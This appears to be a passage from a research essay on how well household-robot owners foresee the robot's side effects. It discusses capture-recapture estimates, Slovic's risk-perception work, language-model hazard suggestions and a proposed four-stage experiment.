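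Comparing separate lists gives a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose two people each list a robot's possible side effects on their own. One names 12 and the other names 10, and six effects appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's effects. If that person finds half of all effects, there are about 20 in total:

$$N\approx\frac{12\times10}{6}=20.$$

Together they have named 16, so about four remain unnamed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but people from similar homes tend to overlook similar things, which makes the estimate too low. Two people who both sleep in beds could list exactly the same items and both miss the hair, so it is better to ask people who live differently.

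Waiting for small harms before asking for labels also means that people recognize damage instead of foreseeing it. This works when damage is frequent, visible and easy to repair, but a label given after a vase breaks comes too late to save it. Small harms can also mislead people about larger ones. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study of flood plains by Kates, who blamed poor preparation on the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". The people in charge tended to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. An owner whose robot has left two faint marks on the wall might similarly assume that faint marks are the worst it can do. People also learn little from small harms about damage that builds up slowly, such as wear on varnish. Slovic and colleagues list slowness in detecting cumulative effects among the reasons even experts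 overlook hazards, and give acid rain from fossil fuels as the example.

People may also stop taking precautions once a robot seems careful. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly damage went up. An owner who has taught a robot to avoid cables may start leaving more of them on the floor.

A language model could suggest hazards for the owner to judge. The *SEAM* results give some support for this, because the models did much better when asked about a danger than when they had to act on it during a task. The results also suggest that if the owner confirms a hazard, the robot's software should put it into the instruction, where a warning had the strongest effect. For a robot with a planner, the equivalent is to add the hazard to the penalty function, which the planner has to account for.

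However, the models in *SEAM* had all the relevant facts on a few pages. Listing what might go wrong in a home that the model has never seen is closer to unprompted foresight. A list of suggestions can also have gaps, and the owner may be less likely to look for them if the list reads fluently. A long list of possible disasters may instead lead the owner to forbid the robot to do safe things. Slovic and colleagues argue that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely. They give the example of leading geneticists who drew attention to the remote risks of recombinant DNA and soon regretted it, as increasingly frightening scenarios attracted publicity.

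### An experiment on unprompted foresight

The people who searched websites and phone apps for risky actions had a similar task, but the buttons on the screen prompted them. In the studies with robot arms, researchers told people which features mattered. None of this work measures how many side effects people fail to think of.

A direct test could use a household robot and a furnished flat. One team would run the robot there until it had found, say, 20 side effects. People who had never seen the robot at work would then go through four stages:

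1. They read what the robot does, look around the flat, and list everything it might damage or disturb.
2. They predict what will happen in particular situations, such as the robot crossing the rug after mopping the kitchen.
3. They read a description of each of the 20 effects and label its severity.
4. They watch recordings of the robot, mark any harm they see, and label its severity again.

The order matters because each stage would reveal answers to the one before it if it came first. If people recognise 18 of the effects in the recordings but list only five at the start, a robot that relies on its owner to raise concerns will miss most of what the owner would object to. Comparing the labels from the last two stages would show whether people can judge the severity of an effect before they see it, a common assumption in methods that use severity labels.

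The researchers could also vary the first stage. Some people would get a plain request, and others a premortem, a full checklist of categories, or the same checklist with half the categories removed. The shortened checklist would repeat the fault-tree experiment with side effects and show whether an incomplete checklist is worse than none. Another group could get a language model's suggestions. The scores should include false alarms and the time people took, because somebody who lists every object in the flat will find nearly all of the effects without helping the robot much.

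The researchers' list of 20 would probably be incomplete too. When a participant names an effect that isn't on it, the team should run the robot again to check for it before counting it as a false alarm.
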